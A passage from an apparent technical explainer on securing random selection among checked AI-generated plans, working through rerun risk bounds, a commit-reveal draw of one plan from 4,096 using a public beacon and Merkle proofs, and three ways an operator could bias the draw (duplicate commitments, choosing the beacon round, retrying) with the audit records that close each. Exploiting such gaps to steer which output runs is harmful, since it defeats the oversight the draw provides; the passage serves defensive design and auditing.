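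Rerunning the sampler after an abstention does less damage, provided the new seed is also beyond anyone's control. One rerun is the same as doubling R. The exact limit on the risk is

ε(1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z.

With Z = 0.1, this rises from 6.5ε for ten rounds to 8.8ε for 20, and it can't exceed ε/Z, or 10ε, even with unlimited reruns. But if the models rarely agree and Z is one in a million, rerunning until an answer appears allows a risk of up to a million times ε. Someone who can also discard finished answers can again choose among m results. Kalai and colleagues warn that harmful outputs and leaked information can accumulate over repeated calls.

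*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less often. After R rejections, it flips a coin to decide whether to return one of the rejected outputs. Whoever controls the coin flip controls that decision, so the flip needs the same protection as the seed.

### A complete draw from 4,096 plans

The grid operator can avoid rerunning any model by having the generator finish all its plans before the seed exists. The seed then only picks a position. Suppose 4,096 plans have passed the checker and one of them is harmful. A complete draw could work as follows:

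1. The operator numbers the plans from 0 to 4,095 and computes the root of a Merkle tree of their salted hashes.
2. It signs a statement S containing the root, the number of plans, the date, the rule for computing the position, and the number of the drand round due at noon. S also says that there will be no retries and includes the hash of a conservative plan to use if the winning plan can't run.
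3. By 11:55, it registers S with several independent servers, which sign receipts showing when it arrived.
4. At noon, drand publishes the random value R for that round. Anyone can compute SHA-256(S ‖ R) and take the remainder after dividing by 4,096.
5. The operator reveals the winning plan, its salt and the 12 hashes that connect it to the root, and then runs the plan.

Because 4,096 is 2^12, there is no modulo bias, and the remainder is the last three hexadecimal digits of the hash. If the hash ends in a3f, the position is 10 × 256 + 3 × 16 + 15 = 2,623. The harmful plan has a 1/4,096 chance of being selected, or about 0.024%.

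### Three remaining choices and the records that remove them

Lim and Yong warn that an operator can regain influence over a check like theirs in three ways: registering several commitments and picking one later, choosing the beacon round, and retrying. Suppose the grid draw leaves one binary choice of each kind, so the operator can register two versions of the list and show only one, use either the noon round or the next, and replace the first result once.

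These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results, or 3 bits of influence. The harmful plan's chance is now at most

8/4,096 = 1/512,

or about 0.2%. If half the plans would suit the operator, however, its chance of getting one of those rises from 50% to 99.6%.

An auditor needs a different record to rule out each choice. The last column gives the bound once the auditor has ruled out that choice and those above it:

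| Choice | Record the auditor needs | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two lists | Every required server's signed list of what the operator registered for that day | 4/4,096 |
| Two rounds | The round number in the signed statement, and receipts dated before that round | 2/4,096 |
| One retry | The no-retry rule in the signed statement, and the grid's control log showing which plan ran | 1/4,096 |

In the design by Karamuk and colleagues, as in NoCherry, the auditor gets the servers' lists by asking the servers directly. This is the only check that must be done online, and it must be done soon after the draw because the servers keep full commitments for a limited time.

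The control log matters because the other records cover only the draw. The operator could publish a valid proof for plan 2,623 and then run a different plan. The regulator should get the log from the grid's own equipment and compare the switching it records with the text of the plan that was drawn.
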